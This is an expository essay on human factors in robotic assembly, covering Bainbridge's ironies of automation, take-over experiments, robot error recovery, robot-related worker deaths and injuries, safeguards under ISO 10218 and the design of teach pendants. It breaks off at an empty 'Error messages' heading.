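In *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems*, Bereiter and Miller (1990) found that even expert maintenance staff had trouble in four areas: collecting background information, thinking of possible causes, testing them, and attempting repairs. On an assembly line, a specialist might not know that the night shift had adjusted a feeder, or might be unable to test a suspicion because the fault appears only at full speed. The specialist could then spend an hour replacing the gripper without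 fixing the fault. Bereiter and Miller recommended changes to plant management as well as to existing equipment and future designs. Management matters in this example because better software would not make up for the night shift's failure to record the adjustment.

Bereiter and Miller suspected that two features of a controller's design, complicated control logic and a hierarchy of display pages, made faults harder to trace. In a three-level hierarchy, a main menu leads to a page for each station, and each station page leads to pages for its devices. A specialist who wants to compare a feeder's sensor with the gripper at the next station has to go up two levels and down two, while remembering the first reading. *Troubleshooting and Human Factors in Automated Manufacturing Systems* (1989) describes a computer-based test of how such hierarchies affect troubleshooting, along with a general model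 of how specialists use information. Designing a realistic test was difficult enough that the two researchers wrote a separate paper about it, *Studying troubleshooting in computer-controlled production systems* (1987).

In *The Human Role in Advanced Manufacturing Systems* (Rouse, 1988), William Rouse described a "technology spiral" in which he thought the usual response to such difficulties could make them worse. Designers add technology to raise performance, and the extra complexity overwhelms the people who maintain the system. The designers then add automatic test equipment, which is also complex and can fail. Rouse drew mostly on aircraft and process plants and noted that data on people in advanced manufacturing were scarce.

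### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why people struggle to take over from automation. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but designers make errors too, and operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and designers may give little thought to supporting the people who do them. Operators generally have to monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

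Taking over a running process requires manual skill. Experienced operators bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the output swings above and below the target. Skill declines without use, especially the feel for how far and when to move a control, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The operator also cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections. Something is probably already wrong when people have to take over, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

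Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of how the process behaves, and this knowledge also fades. People most easily recall what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

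Operators also need to know what the plant is doing, what has just happened, and what will probably happen next. Learning this takes time. Operators who ran the process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information.

People cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, as Mackworth's experiments suggested. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information and more exact criteria, the operator cannot check those decisions as fast as the computer makes them. At most, the operator can judge whether the results seem acceptable, which relies on the same human judgment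 the company considered inadequate for the task.

Bainbridge described the remaining job as "one of the worst types", very boring but very responsible. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be there at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### When the machine can stop

Bainbridge made an exception for systems that are simple and cheap to shut down, which she wrote should shut down automatically. This exception covers much of robotic assembly. An aircraft in flight has to stay under control while its crew looks for the fault, but a robot that has dropped a screw can stand still. Because its operator doesn't have to stabilize anything, the argument about manual control mostly doesn't apply. It still applies when the operator has to move the arm to a new position by hand control or assemble parts in the robot's place.

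The argument about diagnostic knowledge holds almost unchanged. Stopping the machine gives the operator time to think, but doesn't teach the operator how the machine works. Bainbridge recognized that frequent faults provide practice. On the ten-station line in Boothroyd's example, an operator clears about 190 jams in an eight-hour shift and should become very good at clearing them. But if one jam in 10,000 has an unusual cause, such as a cracked mounting that lets a feeder drift, the operator will see it only about once every ten weeks. On a line that seldom stops, even common faults become unfamiliar. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training.

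It is easier to see the current state when the robot has stopped, because the part, the gripper and the half-finished product stay where they were. The operator may still not know what happened just before the stop unless the controller recorded it. Restarting can also be confusing. If the operator removes a misplaced screw by hand and the program goes on to the next step, the robot may finish a product with a screw missing. If other stations keep running from their buffers, the operator has only until those buffers run out.

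How hard it is for an operator to check a controller that makes better decisions than they do depends on what the controller decides. A taught robot repeats a fixed motion, and a person can see whether the screw is in its hole, though they could hardly watch ten stations at once. A computer that schedules many products across several machines is harder to check, because the operator would have to work out whether a different order would have been better.

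Stopping a robot also takes time. A single stop may last only half a minute, but such stops already take up a fifth of the time on Boothroyd's line, and someone may have to go in among the machinery to clear them.

### Tests of take-over

Bainbridge's argument implies that people will take over a system less well after passively monitoring it than after controlling it themselves. Some early tests of this used flight simulators. *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* (Sheridan, 1983) summarizes six studies that MIT graduate students did for NASA between 1975 and 1980.

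In one of them, Yoerger simulated a transport aircraft with four levels of automatic control. People followed a three-dimensional path, and at times the automation failed and left them with the least automatic level. Yoerger expected those who had been using more automation to have a less accurate picture of the aircraft's state, and so to recover less well, but found no difference.

This result is some evidence against Bainbridge's claim about knowledge of the current state, at least for people who are already following a flight closely. It provides little evidence about the decline of skills, which takes far longer than a simulator session. The experiment may also have missed a small difference.

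The controls and displays people had when they took over mattered more. Yoerger had them drop from the most automatic level to various lower ones, and two of these proved unsuitable for recovering from a failure. In one, people set the aircraft's pitch angle, but the display did not match the task. In the other, they set its heading, but could not quickly choose a new heading from the information on the screen and enter it with the control they had. This suggests that engineers should test both an assembly cell's automatic mode and the manual mode the operator has to use after a fault.

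Verplank's experiments with simulated driving tested whether a moderate workload prepares people better for a sudden change of task. The results were hard to interpret. A moderate workload beforehand may have been best when the change came without warning, but worst when people had a warning. Average performance over a whole run was best when there were no outside disturbances.

Studies that Bainbridge cited also had mixed results. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple system better by hand, but that an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. They also noted that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. This may be because the autopilot was already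 dealing with the outside conditions, whereas in an emergency it freed the pilots to think.

Automation can therefore help or hinder a take-over, depending on what it leaves people free to do. None of these experiments involved robotic assembly, where stopping the line removes most of the time pressure. They are more relevant to a fault that does not halt the line, such as a drifting feeder that the operator tries to correct while production continues.

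### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge's recommendations depended on how quickly a process fails. If it can get out of control within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable, they should not build a plant whose failure would have unacceptable consequences. If the failure is somewhat slower, operators can gain time with well-practiced, almost automatic responses. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, operators have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand.

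To maintain skills, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator, which can be quite primitive if it only has to teach the basic behavior of the plant. On an assembly line, the equivalent would be fitting parts by hand. If an operator replaced one station for half an hour of an eight-hour shift and worked at half the machine's speed, a line without buffers would lose about 3% of its output. This would maintain skill at assembly but provide no practice in finding faults. A supervisor could provide that practice by introducing a known fault and letting the operator look for it.

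Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover these faults either. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too large to correct. For example, if a gripper's pads wear down, a robot with force control may squeeze harder to compensate, and the operator will notice nothing until the robot reaches its limit and drops a part. The controller should therefore report unusual corrections even while they are working. If operators have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should use methods and a pace they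 can follow, even if others are technically more efficient. Like Bereiter and Miller, she saw a problem in spreading information across pages, and she advised against making operators switch pages during a single decision.

Computer aid can also make performance worse. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cited, this happened because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. Hasan, another of the MIT students, had more success with an aid that narrowed the search. It compared measurements from a simulated aircraft with separate models of its parts, and people diagnosed failures significantly better than with one model of the whole aircraft. The time to locate a fault improved more than the time to notice it. An assembly controller could similarly compare each feeder, gripper and fixture with its expected behavior to show the operator where to start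 looking.

Later writers have mostly confirmed Bainbridge's diagnosis. In *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, Baxter and colleagues (2012) reviewed three fields in which technology plays a critical role. They concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They also found new ones in cloud computing, where cheap resources let developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later caused accidents, and traces much of her thinking to Jens Rasmussen's work on operators in process plants. Dekker's *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that monitoring is skilled work, because people without the skill would not know what to look for and could not take over.

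These reassessments rest largely on reflection and individual cases, which can show that a problem persists but not how common it is. They also don't establish how much a factory loses when operators' skills decline. Measuring that would require comparing how quickly operators find the same faults before and after a long period of trouble-free running.

### Robots that recover by themselves

If a robot can deal with its own errors, people have fewer faults to diagnose. In the 1970s, Srinivas built a model for each robot action that listed all its possible failures and the signs of each. For example, if a gripper closes where there is no screw, its fingers come closer together than they should. If the gripper loses the screw on the way, its fingers close during the movement. By comparing sensor readings with the list, a robot could identify the failure and choose a response.

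Engineers often lack the foresight to write such a list. *Monitoring robot actions for error detection and recovery* points out that an assembly program can be logically correct, run without error in a simulator and work on the robot most of the time, yet still fail unexpectedly. Even foreseen errors can show up in unforeseen ways. The researchers instead gave the robot knowledge about the task and its surroundings so that it could work out what had gone wrong, and they described a preliminary experiment. Designers also had few records of which faults were common. *Automatic diagnosis of task faults in flexible manufacturing systems* could offer only limited observations of faults in assembly.

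Camarinha-Matos, Seabra Lopes and Barata (1996), in *Integration and Learning in Supervision of Flexible Assembly Systems*, designed a program that divided supervision into monitoring, diagnosis and recovery. It could check conditions before and after each action, or monitor the sensors throughout. In their example, a robot is carrying a part when an unexpected object hits the gripper and shifts the part in its grip. The program detects the deviation, confirms a failure and searches for the cause. The robot then puts the part down in a positioning device and grips it again correctly.

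The program worked at several levels. At the lowest level, a recovery might be a simple reflex, such as retrying a grip. If a level could not explain an error or recover from it, it passed the problem up to the next level, which had more information about the task. Explanations could also vary in detail, from "deviation detected" to an explanation that a pick had failed because the object slid.

Camarinha-Matos and colleagues distinguished failures of an action, such as a part slipping from the gripper, from abnormal conditions around the robot, such as a defective part, and from faults in the equipment or software. A robot generally cannot recover from an equipment fault unless it has a spare device and can reschedule the work. They also found that even the best expert had difficulty specifying which sensor readings indicated which failure, and would forget some of the rarer failures. They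 therefore added one module through which the operator taught the program about normal running and described new errors, and another that used machine learning to turn these examples into rules.

Robots in 2026 learn much more of this behavior from data. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) is a benchmark that tests recovery from failure separately from ordinary success. After a failure, the robot has to work out how the scene changed and restore what it needs before it can continue the original task. Most tests start a robot from a valid position and count how often it completes the task, so a robot that seldom fails can score well even if it cannot recover.

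*Recova* (2026) trains one set of skills for doing a task and another for recovering from failure. An AI agent first diagnoses failures and tries out corrections in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings. On the real robot, the agent monitors progress, chooses a recovery when something goes wrong, checks that the scene is back in order and resumes the task. If no suitable recovery exists, a person demonstrates one, and the demonstration becomes training data. The training method, called DAgger, collects examples from situations that the robot's own actions lead to, including its mistakes.

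With four robot workstations collecting data, this training raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%. The recovery skills raised it to 87.5%, eliminating nearly half of the remaining failures. On one task, the share of attempts that needed a person fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds of data collection. If the last round consisted of 40 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, or eight to nine interventions an hour for a robot that makes an attempt every 30 seconds. On Boothroyd's line, one part in 200 jams. The robots' remaining failure rate of one in eight would be far too high for that line, although its fixed machinery does a much narrower job than the robots in *Recova*.

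Automatic recovery will probably reduce the number of interventions more than it reduces the work. Suppose that 90% of the jams on Boothroyd's line take a person 20 seconds to clear and the other 10% take two minutes, which gives the original average of 30 seconds. If the machine could clear all the easy ones, the operator would deal with about two jams an hour instead of 24. But the operator's clearing work would fall by only 60%, from about 12 minutes an hour to five, because the remaining jams would take four times as long to clear as the original average.

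A robot that corrects its own errors without alerting the operator can also hide a deteriorating machine, as Bainbridge warned about automatic controllers. If a feeder drifts out of place, the robot may at first have to retry one pick in a hundred, then one in ten, and finally be unable to pick up anything. A count of retries at each station would help the operator notice the fault early. When the robot corrects its own errors, the operator would also have fewer chances to practice finding faults, and a person needs that skill to demonstrate a recovery the robot has not yet learned.

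## Entering the robot's workspace to clear a fault

When a robot cannot recover from a fault, a person has to reach in and clear it. This is dangerous because a stationary robot may still have power. Suppose a robot is waiting for a sensor to detect a screw that is stuck in its track. When the operator frees the screw, it slides past the sensor, which signals the controller, and the arm moves to where the operator's hand is.

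Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, mentions two workers who died in similar ways. A robotic platform struck one after a light sensor tripped by accident, and a driverless forklift crushed the other when it restarted while the worker was removing debris from it. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, cites the 2016 death of Regina Elsea, who had entered a robot station with coworkers to clear a sensor fault when the robot started unexpectedly. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, lists a less serious accident with an assembly robot. A coworker accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing the robot, and its arm struck the maintenance worker's hand.

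### A death in Michigan

The best-documented early case is the death of a machine operator at a Michigan die-casting company in July 1984. Researchers from NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute, visited the plant a month later. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, a hydraulic robot took each casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a tank and put it in a press that trimmed off the excess metal. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute. The robot was surrounded by safety rails with an interlocked gate, which stops a machine when someone opens it. But there were gaps of 32 inches between the gate and the die-casting machine and 19 inches between the rails and the press, so a person could walk in without touching the gate.

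The operator was 34, had 15 years' experience and had finished the robot maker's one-week course three weeks earlier. At about 1 p.m. he entered the robot's workspace while it was running, either through a gap or over the rails. He had an air hose, so coworkers thought he was cleaning scrap metal off the floor. The rear of the robot swung around and pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its program was still directing it to complete the movement.

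The man at the next machine could not see the operator, and heard the hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Coworkers struggled to move the robot with its teach pendant. The director of manufacturing freed the operator using a pendant from another robot, but the operator died five days later.

NIOSH concluded that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim", whom coworkers had warned about going in. That conclusion gives too little weight to the layout. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) explains that the company had added the post as a safety device, to restrict the arm if it moved erratically. Neither the operator nor the managers had noticed that the post created a place where the robot could crush someone. Afterward the company closed the gaps with a fence.

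The operator in Michigan was probably cleaning rather than clearing a fault, and the robot had never stopped. Many assembly robots are also smaller than that one and push with less force. But an assembly cell contains many posts, feeders and fixtures against which a robot arm can trap a person or a hand.

### Early accident counts

Sanderson and colleagues compared the Michigan case with four earlier deaths in Japan. One robot pushed a repairman into a grinding machine after he had climbed over a safety fence. Another crushed a worker who had climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. A third worker restarted a robot before getting out of its way, and a fourth was still in a welding robot's workspace when a coworker started the robot. According to Sanderson and colleagues, all five victims were experienced and had gone in to fix a problem themselves, and in each case the robot struck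 from behind and pushed the person against other equipment. Five deaths are too few to show that this pattern is typical, but it would make sense if people concentrate on the fault and turn their backs on the robot.

Injury counts were larger. Sanderson and colleagues cite 18 accidents in Japan, in which unauthorized entry was an important factor, and 36 in Sweden. Of the Swedish accidents, 28 involved robots that handled parts, as assembly robots do. Fifteen of the 36 (42%) happened during repair, programming or set-up, and 14 (39%) during normal operation. An accident that happened while an operator was freeing a jammed part during a production run could fall into either group.

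These shares do not show how dangerous each activity was, because nobody recorded how long people spent on each one. If people near the robots spent one hour in 20 on repair, programming and set-up, the accident rate per hour was about 20 times as high during that work as during normal operation. If they spent half their time on it, the two rates were almost the same.

Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. It is unknown whether this was better or worse than the manual work the robots replaced, because a comparison would need the hours people spent on each. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that estimates of how much robots had improved safety were only speculation. The number of accidents was also uncertain. In *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland*, Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues cite earlier warnings that many cases may have gone unrecorded and that accident classifications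 made robot accidents hard to distinguish from those involving other machines.

### Judging whether a robot has stopped

If a robot stays still long enough, a person may assume that it has stopped for good. In 1990, Mansour Rahimi and Waldemar Karwowski published an experiment in a real industrial setting on how fast people thought a robot could safely move, and how long it had to stand still before they thought it was safe to approach. *Perception of safe robot idle time in virtual reality* examined idle time again with 32 participants and simulated robots. The robot's size and speed both significantly affected how long a pause people considered safe.

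A person cannot tell from a robot's size or speed whether it has power or is about to receive a signal. On an assembly line with buffers, a robot may be idle because the station before it has jammed. If jams take 30 seconds to clear on average, some pauses will last a few seconds and others more than a minute, and any of them can end without warning. NIOSH recommended that trainers emphasize the rule "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped".

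Programming and some troubleshooting require a person to stand close to a moving arm, so the arm has to move slowly. Sanderson and colleagues complained in 1986 that no one had determined by experiment how slow was safe. In *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, subjects had to press a button when a slow arm moved unexpectedly. The researchers measured how far the arm traveled beyond its expected stopping point and how often subjects failed to react. If a person takes one second to respond, an arm moving at 10 centimeters a second travels 10 centimeters, and one moving at 50 centimeters a second travels 50 centimeters.

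Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992), in *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm*, studied how far people wanted to be from a moving robot. Their laboratory robot moved at five speeds from 10 to 50 centimeters a second, forward or swinging in from the left or right. Such judgments can help engineers choose a teaching speed that people will tolerate, but people may misjudge what distance is safe. Their feelings may also have little effect on what they do. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people handled parts alongside a robot in virtual reality. They reported more surprise and fear as the arm moved faster, but speed affected these ratings more than their behavior. The virtual robot could not hurt them, however, and an operator whose line has stopped has more reason to hurry than they did.

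### Safeguards and the time they take

The usual first safeguard is a fence with an interlocked gate. After the gate closes, a restart interlock keeps the robot stopped until someone presses a reset button outside. Light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats can detect a person where there is no fence. For work that requires a moving robot, the controller limits the arm's speed, and the person inside holds an enabling switch. The common type has three positions and allows the robot to move only while held in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard, as a frightened person might, stops the robot.

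Lockout gives stronger protection. The worker disconnects the machine's power, releases any stored energy such as compressed air, and puts a personal padlock on the switch so nobody else can turn the machine on. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for nonroutine work on traditional robots.

Clearing a jam on an assembly line is routine work, however, and every safeguard that adds time to it reduces output. The ten-station line in Boothroyd's example stops about every two and a half minutes, and each jam takes 30 seconds to clear. The table shows what happens if getting in and restarting safely takes longer.

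| Time added to each stop | Downtime | Assemblies per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 480 |
| 10 seconds (a convenient gate) | 25% | 450 |
| 30 seconds (a distant gate and a slow restart) | 33% | 400 |
| 2 minutes (full lockout) | 56% | 267 |

An operator who skips the lockout completes 80% more assemblies. If the machine failed only once every ten hours, a two-minute lockout would reduce production by about 0.3%, and operators would have little reason to skip it. Operators therefore bypass the lockout partly because the line stops so often. Sanderson and colleagues warned that employees sometimes climb over a fence rather than use its interlocked gate, and advised against treating barriers as a cure-all.

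Some faults appear only while the machine has power, so lockout would protect the person troubleshooting but keep them from observing the fault. Sato (1986), in *Safety Assessment of Automated Production Systems Using Microelectronics*, analyzed a station with a robot and a machine tool and found that its main hazards to people arose during troubleshooting in automatic mode.

In a doctoral thesis at Imperial College in London, *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, Jones (1986) investigated production stops and hazards together at six companies that used robots. He used event trees, which trace how one event can lead to an accident through a series of steps. In an invented example, an operator leaves the power on in one entry in 100, and the robot starts to move during one in 100 of those entries. The operator is in its path one time in ten, and then fails to get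 clear one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance of injury per entry.

If every jam on Boothroyd's line required an entry, an operator who worked 230 shifts a year would go in about 43,700 times. At a risk of one injury per million entries, the operator would be injured about once every 23 years. If the operator left the power on in half of all entries, there would be about two injuries a year. Even with the power on, however, 9,999 out of 10,000 entries would cause no injury, so the shortcut would seem safe to an operator who had used it many times. The Michigan operator's coworkers had seen him beside the running robot on earlier occasions.

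According to Sanderson and colleagues, some European countries in the mid-1980s were moving toward less guarding, to avoid a false sense of security and encourage self-discipline. That approach relies on people to judge correctly whether a robot is about to move, and it is doubtful that they can if their judgment depends on its size and speed. It would probably be better to reduce the number of jams, or to put the feeders where an operator can clear them from outside the fence.

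### US deaths and injuries

Layne searched the official US census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths involving robots from 1992 to 2017, or about 1.6 a year. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person. Twenty-four happened during maintenance. The reports describe the kind of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12, at least 29% of all the deaths, the person was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The census listed assembly machinery as the source of injury in nine cases, so the danger extends beyond heavy work such as die casting.

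Reports mentioned maintenance in 42% of the deaths before 2005 and 73% of those afterward. Maintenance may account for a growing share of deaths, but the census began to allow much longer descriptions in 2011, so the later reports may just include more detail.

The death count depends on what counts as a robot. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, which is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Layne notes that "robot" has no unambiguous definition, and used a keyword search followed by a manual review.

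Nonfatal injuries are far more common. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 46 of them from assemblers and fabricators. About 85% were for minor injuries that kept the worker off work for a week at most. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they did not know how many hours people worked near robots, so the fall does not show that the risk per hour decreased. Many claims also lacked the details that matter most for safeguards. In 55% of claims, the researchers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in a third they could not tell whether it had power.

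Suresh and colleagues also cite 77 severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of such reports, calls for systems that can detect individual hands and feet, and for measures to reduce finger amputations. A sensor that detects only a whole person could miss an operator who reaches in for a screw.

### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

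ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished cell. The European Union listed both parts in September 2026, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), that listing ends on January 20, 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive it falls under.

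According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of standards committees, every robot cell must have an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a safeguard such as an interlocked gate triggers. It must also have a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 25 centimeters a second. At that speed, the robot would reach a worker 20 centimeters away in 0.8 seconds, so the limit alone does not make it safe to stand close. An enabling switch is required only under certain conditions.

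By default, the standard also requires the protective stop, the enabling function and the speed limit to meet a reliability level of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment.

A newly required "normal stop" lets people halt the machine safely without dropping what it holds, for example at the end of a shift, so they have less reason to misuse the emergency stop. Part 2 (ISO (2025)) also covers unexpected start-up, people trapped inside the safeguarded space, restart interlocks, and the overriding of protective devices.

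Some robots may work without a fence if they limit their force. The standard sets separate limits for contact that pushes a person away and contact that clamps a person in place, as the post did in Michigan. Pressure limits are especially important for sharp edges, so an arm that is harmless when empty may exceed them when it holds a screw. Engineers therefore have to test the whole application, including the part in the gripper, which is one reason the standard does not use the term "collaborative robot".

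## Teach pendants, panels and screens

If a fixture shifts by 2 millimeters, the robot misses the hole on every cycle until someone reteaches the position. To do this, that person has to carry the teach pendant into the robot's workspace and move the arm with the power on.

In the 1980s, people also used two robot interfaces outside the fence. The controller panel, on the cabinet that held the robot's computer, had switches for power, calibration, operating mode, and starting and stopping the program. Programmers wrote and edited programs at a computer terminal, which could also display the robot's status during production.

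*Human-Machine Interfaces in Industrial Robotics* (Parsons and Mavor, 1988) surveyed teach pendants, panels and screens for the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratory. It covered ten manufacturers (eight American, one Swedish and one Japanese) and had limited information about a second Japanese one. It relied mainly on manuals and on visits to five companies, so it is good evidence of what robot makers offered but weak evidence of how well people could use the equipment.

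### Teaching one position

To teach a robot to put a screw into a hole in a motor's end bell, a person first turns on the power at the controller panel and calibrates the arm, which gives the controller the angle of each joint. Inside the fence, the person then sets the pendant to teaching mode, selects a slow speed and chooses a frame of reference, which determines what each button does. *Perception and orientation issues in human control of robot motion* (Gray Cobb, 1991) describes three choices on the pendant of the PUMA, the robot at the first station of Westinghouse's end-bell line.

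| Frame | What one button moves | Where it helps in assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | A single joint, so the gripper swings along an arc | Freeing an arm from an awkward posture |
| World | The gripper, in a straight line parallel to axes fixed at the robot's base | Moving from hole to hole across a level fixture |
| Tool | The gripper, in a straight line along axes that turn with it | Pushing a part into a tilted hole |

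A small calculation shows why moving one joint at a time is awkward. Seen from above, suppose an arm has two links, each 40 centimeters long. If the shoulder is at angle a and the elbow bends by a further angle b, the gripper is at

x = 40 cos a + 40 cos(a + b)

y = 40 sin a + 40 sin(a + b)

With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, the upper arm points right and the forearm points straight ahead. Turning the shoulder by one degree moves the gripper 7 millimeters forward, but also 7 millimeters to the left. To move the gripper only forward, the elbow has to turn back by one degree at the same time. In the world frame, the controller calculates both joint movements when the person presses the forward button. Parsons and Mavor considered straight-line control perhaps the most significant innovation for people who program robots. One manufacturer in their survey still offered only joint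 control.

When the gripper is near the hole, the person turns the gripper until the screw points straight in, then makes the final adjustments by eye. The pendant is portable mainly because nobody can judge the fit from outside the fence. Gray Cobb cites a programmer of welding robots who worked within a few inches of the weld and kept one hand on the robot to feel any unexpected movement.

The person then presses the record button, and the controller stores the position and orientation. On the PUMA, the programmer could instead type "HERE" and a name, such as "PLACE", at the terminal. The line "MOVE PLACE" in the program would send the gripper back to that position.

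The controller does not store the route the arm takes during teaching. If a person steers the arm around a feeder and records only its position at the hole, the robot may take a direct path in playback and hit the feeder. To prevent this, the person can record another point above the hole and have the robot pass through it. Playback is also faster than teaching, so the program needs a slow test before production resumes.

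In assembly, movements may be only a small part of the program. The robot also has to open and close its gripper, wait for signals from a feeder, and respond if no screw arrives. Programmers usually wrote these steps at the terminal, which meant going back and forth through the gate. If a job has 30 positions and each requires one 20-second trip, the walking takes ten minutes, during which the ten-station line in Boothroyd's example would have made 80 assemblies.

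Manufacturers tried to reduce these trips by putting more functions on the pendant or by making the terminal portable. Small assembly robots sometimes made the trips unnecessary, because a programmer could sit at a terminal beside the robot, push the arm into place by hand and see the alignment directly. Parsons thought that some of these installations did not need a pendant, so the difficulties with pendants apply mainly to larger assembly robots.

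### Pendants of every kind

Parsons and Mavor found no two pendants alike. They had 21 to 46 buttons and switches, which controlled 25 to 89 functions, and displays of one to eight lines. The pendant with 89 functions, made by American Cimflex, fitted them onto 19 buttons, most of which had five labels. Three colored shift keys selected among the labels, and a joystick moved the arm. Users complained that the joystick got in the way of the buttons, tended to make them overshoot a position, and was likely to break if they dropped the pendant. The company replaced the joystick with buttons and moved many of the functions into menus.

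The pendants also differed greatly in weight. In a 1984 study of ten pendants, P. E. Levosinski found that many weighed 8 to 15 pounds and that some were too large to handle with one hand. Parsons and Mavor thought pendants were generally much lighter, with some weighing as little as 2 pounds, but did not measure them systematically. Pendants also had to be sturdy, since they would probably be dropped on a concrete floor at some point.

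The meaning of a red light varied between robots. The US military's design standard reserved red for warnings, but red light-emitting diodes were the cheapest, and some robot makers used them to show normal running. An industry committee drafting a standard for pendants adopted the military color code but required only flashing red lights to be warnings, so a steady red light could mean normal running. This saved manufacturers money, but operators could easily misread a light if they glanced at it between flashes or were used to machines where steady red meant trouble.

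Parsons and Mavor asked whether programmers might become confused when they moved between different robots in the same plant, and found that the industry had rarely raised the question. Gray Cobb interviewed 15 operators at Ford's Transit van plant in Southampton, England, where each of three automated lines had mostly one type of robot. On every line, the operators preferred the pendant of the robot they used most. This suggests that familiarity matters a great deal, but it does not show how many errors people make when they switch. The operators cared more about finding the keys by touch than about labels, because they watched the robot while moving it.

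Guidelines differed on how to simplify pendants. The proposed American standard of 1988 recommended combining two or more controls into one where this was justifiable and feasible. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advised in 1989 against controls with several functions, especially for moving the robot, because they were slow and confusing. Both recommended small, light pendants with few controls, but a designer who must accommodate 89 functions cannot easily use few buttons if each has only one function. Parsons complained that the American draft so far consisted mostly of sections copied from the military standard.

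### Where the operator stands

A person facing a robot sees its movements reversed. In the world frame, the same button might move the gripper toward someone standing in front of the robot and away from someone standing behind it. The British guidelines warned that "robot-left is not always operator-left" and suggested floor markings to help people orient themselves. Japanese guidelines recommended marking the direction of each axis on both the robot and the pendant.

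The Swedish manufacturer ASEA reported that the joystick on its teach pendant reduced positioning time by an average of 25% compared with buttons. Parsons and Mavor found no other test of a pendant's speed or accuracy in their survey. But ASEA did not publish the number of programmers or the details of the task, so the result is hard to judge.

Gray Cobb describes a 1987 experiment at the Health and Safety Executive in which people did better with a joystick from some positions and with buttons from others. Eighteen people with no experience of robots moved two joints of a small research robot in directions shown on a board. From the front, they made almost no errors with the joystick but chose wrongly 25% of the time with the buttons. The joystick was also better from behind, but the buttons were better from the side. Error rates were between 25% and 44% in every case except the joystick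 from the front.

If a beginner makes the wrong move a quarter of the time and needs four moves to reach a hole, about two attempts in three will include at least one wrong move. At the usual speed limit for teaching, 25 centimeters a second, an arm that goes the wrong way for half a second travels 12.5 centimeters, which is enough to bend a fixture or trap a hand. Experienced operators should do much better, since beginners in a Canadian experiment improved for about 20 repetitions of a peg-in-hole task.

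Gray Cobb's own experiments with a PUMA suggest that a better control would solve only part of the problem. People described the same movement inconsistently when they saw it from different positions. The arm's posture mattered too, because a PUMA can flip its upper arm to the other side of its base, which reverses how some joint movements look. People chose a control according to the movement they perceived. Gray Cobb found no particular difference in errors between control designs and concluded that recognizing these reversals mattered more than control design. If so, standard pendants would make it easier to switch robots, but operators would still need practice working from different sides of the machine.

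### Error messages

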